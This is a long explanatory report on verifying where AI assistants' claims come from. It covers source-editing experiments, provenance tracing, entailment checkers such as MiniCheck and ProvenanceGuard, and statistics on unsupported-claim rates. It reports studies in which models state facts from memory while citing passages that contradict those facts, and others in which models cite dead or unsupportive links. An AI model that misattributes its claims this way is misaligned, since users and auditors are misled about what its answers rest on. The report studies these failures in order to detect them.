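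Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, built an experiment on the same idea. They looked for answers that shared a number or date with the retrieved passages, replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory. After one edit, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. After another, it still dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited text gave 1866.

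The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters), and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four models that reliably added citations did so for 89–100% of these claims, about as often as for claims from the passages, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the claims from memory.

These rates are well below the 57% from Wallat and colleagues' planted-phrase test, but that test instead measured whether a model cites a document that gives no support, and its highest figure came from a setup meant to provoke the error. Abbas and colleagues also found that their first version had left the true value visible in some passage titles. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

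The size of the edit matters too. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the small edits give the better estimate of how often models ignore their documents. In about a quarter of the records, the largest Qwen model gave a more helpful answer, which included the document's false value, the value from its training and a warning that the source looked wrong.

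Detecting reliance without such edits is difficult. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite had an AUC of 0.507, which is close to chance. Abbas and colleagues think removing a passage fails here because the model can use another passage or its memory instead. The best signal compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the documents. It averaged an AUC of about 0.79, but at most 45% of the resulting flags were correct. This signal also measures what a model has memorized rather than what it uses to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 220 of the questions without documents, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

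Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment checkers did no better than chance, and they attribute this to models citing sources that agree with their claims. That explanation holds in ordinary use, where a checker rightly passes a page that agrees with the claim, whether or not the model relied on it. It doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages *contradicted* the claims the models made from memory, and a good checker should have detected that. The failure seems to come from the small entailment models the researchers used.

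In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B determines whether it cites a source. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation. Given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, the decision to cite depended heavily on the name "Uganda" appearing in both. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the parts of the network that promote citation restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers.

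This suggests that answering and citing run partly in parallel. But the researchers could not confirm this because they did not trace how the model produces its answers. Their detailed analysis also covers only one small model with one document at a time. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models, reporting that frontier models scored better on standard text measures in scientific question answering because they drew on memory instead of the retrieved text.

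If it matters whether the assistant relied on a source for a claim, an investigator can test this later by removing or editing the source and rerunning the model, provided the log contains the full context and the same model is still available.

### Answers written in several steps

Some systems summarize documents, combine the summaries and then write an answer from the result. Comparing the answer with the original documents can reveal an error but not the step that introduced it. VeriTrail, from Microsoft, works backwards through the steps. It needs a record of every text in the process and of which texts were used to write each one.

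VeriTrail checks each claim in the final answer first against the texts used directly to generate that answer. It numbers their sentences, and a language model picks the numbers of those that strongly imply the claim is true or false. Software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the trail cannot contain an invented sentence. The language model then gives one of three verdicts: fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.

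If the verdict is "fully supported" or "inconclusive", VeriTrail next checks the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If the verdict is "not fully supported", it checks the inputs of *all* the texts it has just checked, in case it missed something. It stops when it reaches the original documents or after a chosen number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts. If a summary supports the claim but the text behind it does not, VeriTrail attributes the error to the step that produced the summary.

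In an example from Microsoft, VeriTrail checks the claim that legislators have tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the US. It traces the claim through three intermediate texts to a news passage about a North Carolina bill to cap the price of insulin, and labels it "fully supported". A strict reader might object that the passage covers one product in one state, but the trail at least makes that easy to see.

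The researchers tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. The table gives the precision and recall of its flags on unsupported claims, in percent. The comparison method retrieves the 15 chunks of the original text most similar to the claim and judges the claim from those.

| Method | Books: precision | Books: recall | News: precision | News: recall |
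|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one negative verdict | 44.1 | 86.5 | 55.1 | 89.8 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 75.6 | 70.8 | 84.5 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval of similar chunks | 39.6 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 57.5 |

VeriTrail catches most unsupported claims when it stops after one negative verdict, but more than half of its flags on the book summaries are false. Its flags are far more reliable if it waits for three negative verdicts, but it then misses 44% of the unsupported claims about news. With three, it catches about as many errors as simple retrieval and raises far fewer false flags.

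The same team built the method and both datasets, and none of the material was medical. Storage is another obstacle, since the graphs in one dataset averaged 114,368 texts each. The trail is still better evidence of a claim's origin than a later search for sources, because it includes only texts that went into each step. But it can't rule out that a model wrote a sentence from memory that happened to match its input.

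### Claims that come from training

When the assistant answers without searching, there is no document to link. The log should record that no search took place, which is different from a search that found no support. A developer can then look for evidence afterwards or search the training data.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes the second route, searching trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works. For each word of an answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs word for word in the training data. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index that makes searches fast even in an enormous collection. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. For an answer about Celine Dion, one of the matches was "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

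Exact matching works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but in passages longer than 15 tokens the renamed variables broke up the matches and the true source no longer ranked first. Assistants often paraphrase, so a missing match is little evidence of where a claim came from.

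A match doesn't prove much either, because thousands of documents may contain the same phrase. *Fact tracing* instead looks for the training examples that *cause* a model to state a fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark for it. Researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, keep the facts that it gets right only afterwards, and test whether a tracing method can find the abstracts that express those facts. The test is fair because the researchers know what the model has just learned. Nobody knows this about a commercial assistant, and usually only its developer has the training data.

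Even after a successful trace, a user would still need a reason to believe the claim. If the claim that three days of ibuprofen are safe with lisinopril were traced to an old forum post, the post might explain why the assistant wrote it but would be no reason to take the drug.

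## Checking whether the source supports the claim

Once a claim has a candidate source, a checker decides whether the source supports it. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a public ranking of checkers, calls this kind of support grounded factuality. The checker reads only the passage it receives, so if the linking step supplied the wrong one, even a perfect checker will flag a claim that another document supports.

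### The main kinds of checker

The smallest checkers are entailment models, which return a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. SummaC, designed to check summaries, uses a model with 60 million parameters (numerical weights). AlignScore has 355 million and was trained on 4.7 million examples from several language tasks. These models are fast and need little computing power, but they tend to miss part of a long claim and often fail when the evidence is spread over several sentences.

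*MiniCheck* introduces training data designed to correct these two weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences together. For example, one sentence might say that ibuprofen belongs to a group of painkillers called NSAIDs, and another that NSAIDs can weaken lisinopril. GPT-4 then rewrote each document without one of the two sentences, so that it no longer supported the claim. A second set came from deleting one sentence at a time from real documents. About 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset were enough to train a model with 770 million parameters.

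"MiniCheck: Efficient Fact-Checking of LLMs on Grounding Documents" compared checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck reached 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3%, AlignScore 70.4% and the better version of SummaC 67.9%. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

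A large language model can also act as the judge without further training, using a prompt that contains the claim and the passage. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) added nine worked examples to the prompt, which improved the results of 11 of the 12 models tested. The larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse than the best of these models on claims that take several steps of reasoning. In 2026 several companies released a cheaper alternative, the decision model, which answers a fixed-choice question with a probability and writes no text.

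### How accurate the best checkers are

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the leaderboard as of November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, also called GauntletScore, combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. It scored 79.5%, level with the best decision model, nimble-v4-max. The order at the top means little, because Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and the margin of error is about one point either way. The benchmark has gained a dataset since 2024. On the other ten, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, compared with GPT-4's earlier 75.3%, a gain of about three points in two and a half years.

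Checkers with similar scores can make very different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with a decision model called Jev on the same 495 claims. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra missed 14% of the unsupported claims, while Jev missed 23%. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra also wrongly flagged 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, and Jev cost about five cents.

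CustomGPT.ai, a chatbot company, employs do Rosario and Atef. Their prompt asked GPT-6 Astra for only a label, and the model usually answered without reasoning first, so a prompt that invites reasoning might do better. They also tried sending only Jev's less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost to $2.92 but still missed 19% of unsupported claims, and sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for separate miss and false-flag rates, measured on claims like those the assistant will make.

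Answers to specialist questions are especially hard to check. The ExpertQA part of the benchmark consists of answers to questions that experts wrote about their own fields. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, not far above guessing, and the leading systems of November 2026 scored about the same, between 59.0% and 60.6%.

The labels may be part of the explanation. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made on *AttributionBench*, an earlier benchmark that includes ExpertQA. About two thirds came from overlooked details, and better models should make fewer of these errors. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page and the model had only an excerpt, which a better model cannot fix. A claim log should store the exact text that the checker received, so that later reviewers can judge its verdict on the same evidence.

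### ProvenanceGuard, step by step

ProvenanceGuard, the checker from Alvarez and colleagues used earlier to illustrate precision and recall, combines several of these methods. It reads the record of an assistant that calls tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to databases and other software. Each tool result keeps its own identifier, so the checker never mixes up the documents. Suppose it receives the invented answer's claim, credited to the user's health record, that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril.

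1. **Choosing the source.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. ProvenanceGuard splits each source s into n chunks with embeddings e₁ to e_n and averages them:

   r_s = (e₁ + … + e_n) / n

   It then compares this average with the embedding q of the claim and picks the source with the highest cosine similarity:

   cos(q, r_s) = (q · r_s) / (|q| |r_s|)

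The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For this claim, the ibuprofen label should have the highest similarity.

2. **Testing entailment.** The software selects the part of the label most relevant to the claim, up to 1,500 characters, and an entailment model labels the pair. It also estimates from the model's internal attention weights how many of the claim's words have a counterpart in the passage. If fewer than 70% do, the claim stays blocked.

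3. **Checking the numbers.** Every number, date and identifier in the claim must appear in the passage. If the answer gave the user's last reading as 142/98 and the record had 148/92, the claim would fail even if the entailment model had accepted it.

4. **Applying the threshold.** A random forest, a set of 400 small decision trees, combines the similarity, the entailment result, the shared words and any missing numbers into one probability that the source supports the claim. Claims need at least 0.65 to pass. Alvarez and colleagues trained the forest on 1,597 claims and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on another 367.

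5. **Comparing the stated source.** A separate test looks for phrases such as "your health record" or "published studies" and compares them with the source chosen in the first step. Here the two differ, so the verdict is "supported; stated source wrong". If the answer names no source, the test assumes that facts about the patient come from the patient's record and general medical facts from the literature. It marks unclear cases as unavailable.

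ProvenanceGuard blocks the whole answer if any claim fails, and then tries to repair it.

The fourth step improves accuracy a great deal. An early version that took the entailment model's labels at face value gave the right verdict for only 36% of the test claims, compared with 81% for the final version. The strict number check is harder to assess because Alvarez and colleagues didn't test it separately. In GauntletScore, a similar rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Differences in units could cause such false flags. The published rules for ProvenanceGuard don't mention converting units, so the check might reject a claim of "4 grams" when the leaflet gives the dose as 4,000 mg.

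Choosing a single source also creates a problem for personal advice. To support "Ibuprofen can weaken the blood-pressure drug you take", a checker needs the drug label, which describes the interaction, and the user's health record, which shows the prescription. Neither document supports the claim alone, so a checker that reads one at a time will probably flag the claim as unsupported.

### ProvenanceGuard's results

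Alvarez and colleagues collected 281 recorded runs of a medical assistant that searches patient records and the research literature. They set aside 40 runs for the final test. The 361 claims in the earlier worked example, 139 of them unsupported, came from those 40 runs. They ran four other checkers on the same claims. RAGAS Faithfulness, from a toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems, uses a language model to judge each statement. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

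| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Missed | False flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 138 | 1 | 67 | 0.673 | 0.993 | 0.802 |
| MiniCheck | 135 | 4 | 71 | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.783 |
| RAGAS Faithfulness | 124 | 15 | 64 | 0.660 | 0.892 | 0.758 |
| AlignScore | 131 | 8 | 126 | 0.510 | 0.942 | 0.662 |
| SummaC | 61 | 78 | 80 | 0.433 | 0.439 | 0.436 |

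ProvenanceGuard's lead over MiniCheck could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for its F1 runs from 0.664 to 0.900. SummaC's result is worse than it looks, because a program that flagged all 361 claims without reading them would get an F1 of 0.556.

Alvarez and colleagues kept a version of ProvenanceGuard that didn't have the highest F1. Another version scored higher, at 0.816, and its rates imply 48 false flags instead of 67, but also ten misses instead of one. They chose fewer misses because they had in mind the review of sensitive data, where a wrongly blocked answer is better than a wrongly approved one. If a consumer assistant warned about 30% of its well-supported claims, its users might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

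The other checkers pool all the documents and don't report which one supports a claim. ProvenanceGuard named the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because each of these claims had at most two candidate sources, so guessing would have been right at least half the time.

Alvarez and colleagues then built a harder set with about ten candidates per claim, many of them on the same topic or from another patient's chart. F1 for blocking stayed high, at 0.846, but ProvenanceGuard picked the right source for only 50.3% of claims. It got both the source and its relation to the claim (for example, that the source supports it) right for 22.9% of claims, and for 12.7% of those where the wrong candidate was a similar chart or patient. A system can therefore be good at blocking unsupported claims and still enter the wrong document in a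 claim log's "supporting source" field half the time, which would matter a great deal in an investigation.

The test of the stated source has less evidence behind it. None of the 361 test claims credited the wrong source, so Alvarez and colleagues made 50 that did by swapping the stated source in otherwise genuine material. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50, but each had a single, explicit swap. An answer that only implies the wrong source would be harder to catch.

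The test was also favourable in that all the runs came from one medical assistant and the claims were already split. The program that splits answers into claims in live use kept numbers and similar details intact in only 56% of the claims that contained them, which would undermine the number check. A small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, assigned the labels, and human experts reviewed all 361. A model also labelled the harder set, but experts did not review those labels.

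### Do expensive judges do better?

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models as judges in July 2026. They used one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, with 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. They had deliberately altered about 60% of the claims. For example, one claim called the Taylor series a *finite* sum but cited a textbook that defines it as infinite.

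Each judge assessed whether the page in every pair was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts. F1 here measures how well a judge identifies *good* citations, the reverse of its use above. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Costs are multiples of the cheapest judge's.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1, support | Kappa, support | F1, relevance |
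|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 | 0.590 | 0.851 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 | 0.653 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.580 | 0.888 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 | 0.615 | 0.819 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.866 |

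These results suggest that more expensive judges are little better than cheaper ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support, but the 95% intervals of all eight judges overlap. GPT-5-mini was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on relevance, at about a fourteenth of the price.

The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, even those with the subtlest edits. Their main error was rejecting good citations. Depending on the judge, between 18% and 47% of supported claims failed the support test and would be falsely flagged in a live system.

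The labels are the weak point of this benchmark. Six language models first judged every pair, then one human reviewed all their decisions and settled the 378 of 1,248 on which the models disagreed. The six included GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, the two judges with the highest scores. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap does not drive their findings on cost, because the two are at opposite ends of the price range. It could still have raised both scores, and on the disputed pairs GPT-5.4-mini overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on support. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) had a similar problem. It reported about 85% accuracy for GPT-4 as a judge of answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but warned that GPT-4 had also written those answers.

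### When people disagree

Human labels are less reliable than these scores suggest. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both judged whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support, and they chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs.

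Much of the disagreement was about partial support. GPT-4o chose that label for 36% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the assessors. It chose "no support" for 18%, compared with 35% for the assessors. A second person judged a sample of the disputed pairs without help, and agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of them and with the first assessor on 31%.

The assessors and GPT-4o both made plain mistakes. One assessor marked "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Assessors also sometimes marked full support for claims that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already knew them. GPT-4o tended to overlook the end of a sentence, or to mark partial support when the passage only shared the sentence's theme.

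For another set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The different topics may partly explain the rise, but people probably lean towards a verdict they have already seen. The reviewer in Leung and colleagues' benchmark also started from the models' decisions, as will anyone who reviews a claim log that displays the checker's verdict first.

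Many benchmark labels are open to dispute for similar reasons. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and found 9% ambiguous and 7% mislabelled. In one ambiguous example, a reader has to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Another kind of ambiguity arises when the source gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. When they removed the ambiguous examples and corrected the wrong labels, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a newer trained checker, uses the cleaned examples, but the leaderboard figures from November 2026 are still based on the original labels. Some of the errors counted in a score of 79.5% are therefore errors in the labels, so the score doesn't mean that the checker was wrong about one claim in five.

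Scoring rules treat partial support differently. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) gives it half credit, which is reasonable for comparing assistants but not for warning a patient. The sentence about paracetamol would earn half a point even though its unsupported half is the dangerous one. MiniCheck has only two verdicts, so a claim that the source contradicts gets the same verdict as one that the source doesn't mention. To log the difference, a developer needs a checker with a separate verdict for contradiction.

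### Supported claims that are false

None of these methods checks whether the source is right. Alvarez and colleagues say they do not try to prove a source clinically correct. If a nurse typed 148/92 into the health record when the reading was 128/92, a claim that the user's blood pressure was 148/92 would match the record and pass with a score near 1.

Checkers can also miss conflicts between sources. MiniCheck passes a claim if any one document supports it, so a claim based on an old leaflet can pass even when a newer drug label contradicts it, and each additional document increases the chance that a false claim will pass. ProvenanceGuard checks a claim against the source most similar to it, which may not be the most recent or reliable one. A developer can reduce this risk by checking each claim against every retrieved document and logging contradictions as well as support. The log should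 also contain each document's date and publisher. An investigator can then find out that the assistant relied on a superseded label, but would need evidence from outside the log to show that the label was wrong.

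## Measuring how often an assistant makes unsupported statements

A checker that is useful for one assistant can be nearly useless for another, depending on how often each makes unsupported statements. A benchmark can't measure this base rate, because the rate varies with the assistant, its users and the documents it can search. The developer or an auditor has to estimate it by having people label a sample of the claims the assistant makes in actual use.

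### Drawing questions and claims

The best test questions are a random sample from the assistant's recent conversations. Outside researchers rarely have access to those, so they often use real search queries instead. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, for example, Hu, Baumann and colleagues used 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy.

Filtering the questions changes what the error rate measures. For *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) took questions from real traffic to a cryptocurrency assistant and removed near-duplicates and questions that needed no search. The remaining 198 are a demanding test for comparing models, but an error rate on them wouldn't describe what the average user gets. The sample should also include later turns of conversations. In *HalluHard* (2026), a set of 950 deliberately difficult conversations, errors became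 more common in later turns because earlier errors carried over.

Two people should label each claim independently, using the same source text and without seeing the checker's verdict. They need a rule, set in advance, for partly supported claims. *GANDR* (2026), which presents a checker for legal answers, had two law-trained annotators label 148 claims this way. But the annotators saw only the claims the tool had extracted, so they couldn't notice any it had left out.

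Labellers should therefore read some whole answers too. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had annotators read 100 AI Overviews in full. These are the summaries Google shows above its search results. The program had extracted 1,379 claims, and the annotators found 273 facts it had missed.

Annotating 500 claims would take each person less than three hours at the pace of the two annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), who needed 10 to 20 seconds per item. Both had experience in fact-checking, and claims about drugs would probably take longer.

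### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between labellers looks high whenever unsupported claims are rare. If two people each marked 8% of claims at random, they would still agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two labellers agree on 95% of claims, kappa is only 0.66. The annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* reached a kappa of 0.83 before discussing their disagreements. In *Beyond fabrication*, the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims, shuffled and renamed, to test self-consistency. A low kappa is a reason to rewrite the instructions before labelling more claims.

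### The interval around the estimate

Suppose people find 40 unsupported claims among 500. The estimated base rate p is 0.08, and the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/500)

or 5.6% to 10.4%.

This formula assumes that the claims are independent. Claims from one answer usually aren't, because an assistant that misreads one document may get several claims wrong. If every answer contributes m claims, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

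D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correlation ρ is 0 if the claims in an answer are unrelated and 1 if each answer's claims are either all supported or all unsupported. Suppose the 500 claims come from 50 answers with ten claims each, and ρ is 0.2. Then D is 2.8, the sample is equivalent to about 179 independent claims, and the interval widens to between 4.0% and 12.0%. Labelling more answers, with fewer claims from each, would narrow the interval.

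Treating errors as independent can make the interval much narrower. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. Their review confirmed 10.5% of 5,898 suspected errors. The interval was 9.7% to 11.3% when they treated the suspected errors as independent, and about twice as wide, 8.9% to 12.1%, when they did not. Neither interval accounts for labelling mistakes or for questions that don't represent the users.

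### Using the checker to choose claims

A checker can make the labelling more efficient. Suppose it flags 10% of all claims, and people label 250 flagged claims and 250 unflagged ones. They find 150 unsupported claims in the first group and 5 in the second. The raw share, 155 of 500, is 31%, but flagged claims are heavily overrepresented. Weighting each group by its real size gives

0.1 × 150/250 + 0.9 × 5/250 = 0.078

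or 7.8%. If the claims are independent, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a simple random sample of 500. *GANDR* and *Beyond fabrication* both describe samples stratified by the checker's verdict, so the raw share of bad claims in either sample isn't a base rate.

Counting flags without any human labels doesn't work. At a true base rate of 5%, ProvenanceGuard's error rates from the earlier test would lead it to flag about 34% of claims. A standard correction is

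base rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

The formula recovers the correct figure of 5% only if the checker performs in use exactly as it did in the test. If its false-flag rate had fallen from 30% in the test to 28% in use, the formula would give 2%.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it but be unreliable. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) distinguishes similar questions and adds that a source must suit the user's situation. Suppose the assistant cites a web page for its claim that three days of ibuprofen are safe with lisinopril. The link might not work, or it might lead to the drug label, which doesn't mention three days, or to a supplement shop's blog that makes the claim without evidence. Software can detect the first problem and a checker can detect the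 second, but the third requires judging the publisher.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often ten models and research agents cited web addresses that don't exist. They tried to open each cited address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Depending on the model, 5–18% of addresses didn't open. This included 3–13% that also had no archived copy and so had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call the 3–13% range a lower bound, although it could include real pages that the archive never saved.

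Those ten models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current, and neither are the three newer ones that Rao and colleagues tested on experts' questions. The share of dead links was 8.5% for GPT-5.1, 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's share rose to 17.4% on questions about healthcare and medicine.

This failure is the easiest to fix. When the three newer models could call a link-checking tool and correct their answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1% of all links. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but most of those pages existed.

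### Real sources that don't support the claim

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, tested whether the sources that language models cited in medical answers supported the statements in those answers. Peng and Feng note that working links did not guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieved documents. Later papers disagree about whether the study's widely repeated range of 50–90% without full support refers to citations (Eswaran and colleagues) or statements (Xu and colleagues). The range describes models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not show how often a current assistant makes unsupported statements.

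In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to 30 common questions in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash at the time, so these results are also out of date.

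The journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of answers. This category combines different failures, including links to nonexistent pages and satire presented as fact. In another case, Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* called Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian, but the cited page did not contain this.

The category also includes answers with no direct link, which came mostly from Gemini. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for the other two. These problems made its answers hard to verify, but in the published counts for the general question about factual accuracy, Gemini had the lowest share of significant problems, 14%, compared with 16–20% for the others.

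For AI Overviews, the most detailed figures come from Xu and colleagues. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split these into claims and compared them with the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported:

- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%.
- The cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

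The true rate could be lower, because the researchers didn't collect the text of cited social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. It could also be higher. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but only 20 of the 100 came from the group marked as clearly supported, which contains 85% of all claims. If one in 20 claims in that group were unsupported, the rate would rise to about 15%.

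Health had the lowest rate of unsupported claims of any topic, at 5.2%, but only 74 overviews were about health, which is around 950 claims if they were of average length. Treating the claims as independent gives an interval of about 3.8% to 6.6%, and an interval twice as wide, as in the scribe study, would be roughly 2.4% to 8%. Climate had the highest rate, at 52%, mainly because weather pages had changed before the researchers could save them. Developers can avoid this problem by saving a snapshot of the sources with each answer.

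Other evidence on health overviews is more limited. Search Engine Journal reported that the *Guardian* collected examples of misleading ones in January 2026 and that Google disputed them. Such examples can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

Newer models still often cite sources that don't fully support their claims, as Amani and colleagues and the Johns Hopkins quote study both found.

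### Supported claims from unreliable sources

Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (November 2026) describes how often assistants cite businesses that sell treatments. Researchers queried six chatbots from five cities in Europe and North America, asking questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, 23.4% of which led to such businesses.

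| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Only 3.7% of all links went to government and other public institutions. About 17% of the commercial links went to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism, which the questions had not mentioned. The researchers think those clinics published pages about stem cells to attract search traffic.

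The study classified sources by type. It didn't measure whether each page supported the claim or whether the claim was true, and a clinic's page can be accurate. But many of the businesses made unsupported claims about treating these conditions, so an assistant that repeated them faithfully would mislead patients. If a claim log recorded each source's publisher, a developer could calculate this share for its own assistant.

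More credible sources don't ensure better support either. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of the sites an overview cited and the share of the overview's claims that those sites supported. The second and third failures therefore need separate measurements.

### Why these rates can't be ranked

The studies count different things:

| Study | What it counts | What it treats as a failure | Rate |
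|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, ten older models | Web addresses | No sign that the page ever existed | 3–13% |
| EBU and BBC | News answers | Significant sourcing problem, including no direct link | 31% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews | No consistent support in the cited pages | 11.0% |
| *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search | Claims in difficult conversations | Source missing or doesn't support the claim | About 30% |
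| Fox and colleagues | Medical notes by AI scribes | At least one confirmed error | 31.3% |
| Simon Fraser University | Links | Page belongs to a business selling treatments | 23.4% |

The same unsupported claims can produce a low or a high rate, depending on whether claims or whole answers are counted. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one. This helps explain an apparently much worse result from the AI startup Oumi, which tested 4,326 overviews for the *New York Times*. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* reports that 91% of the answers were accurate with Gemini 3, up from 85% with Gemini 2, but more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. Oumi counted whole answers, so an answer with a single unsupported detail counted as not fully supported.

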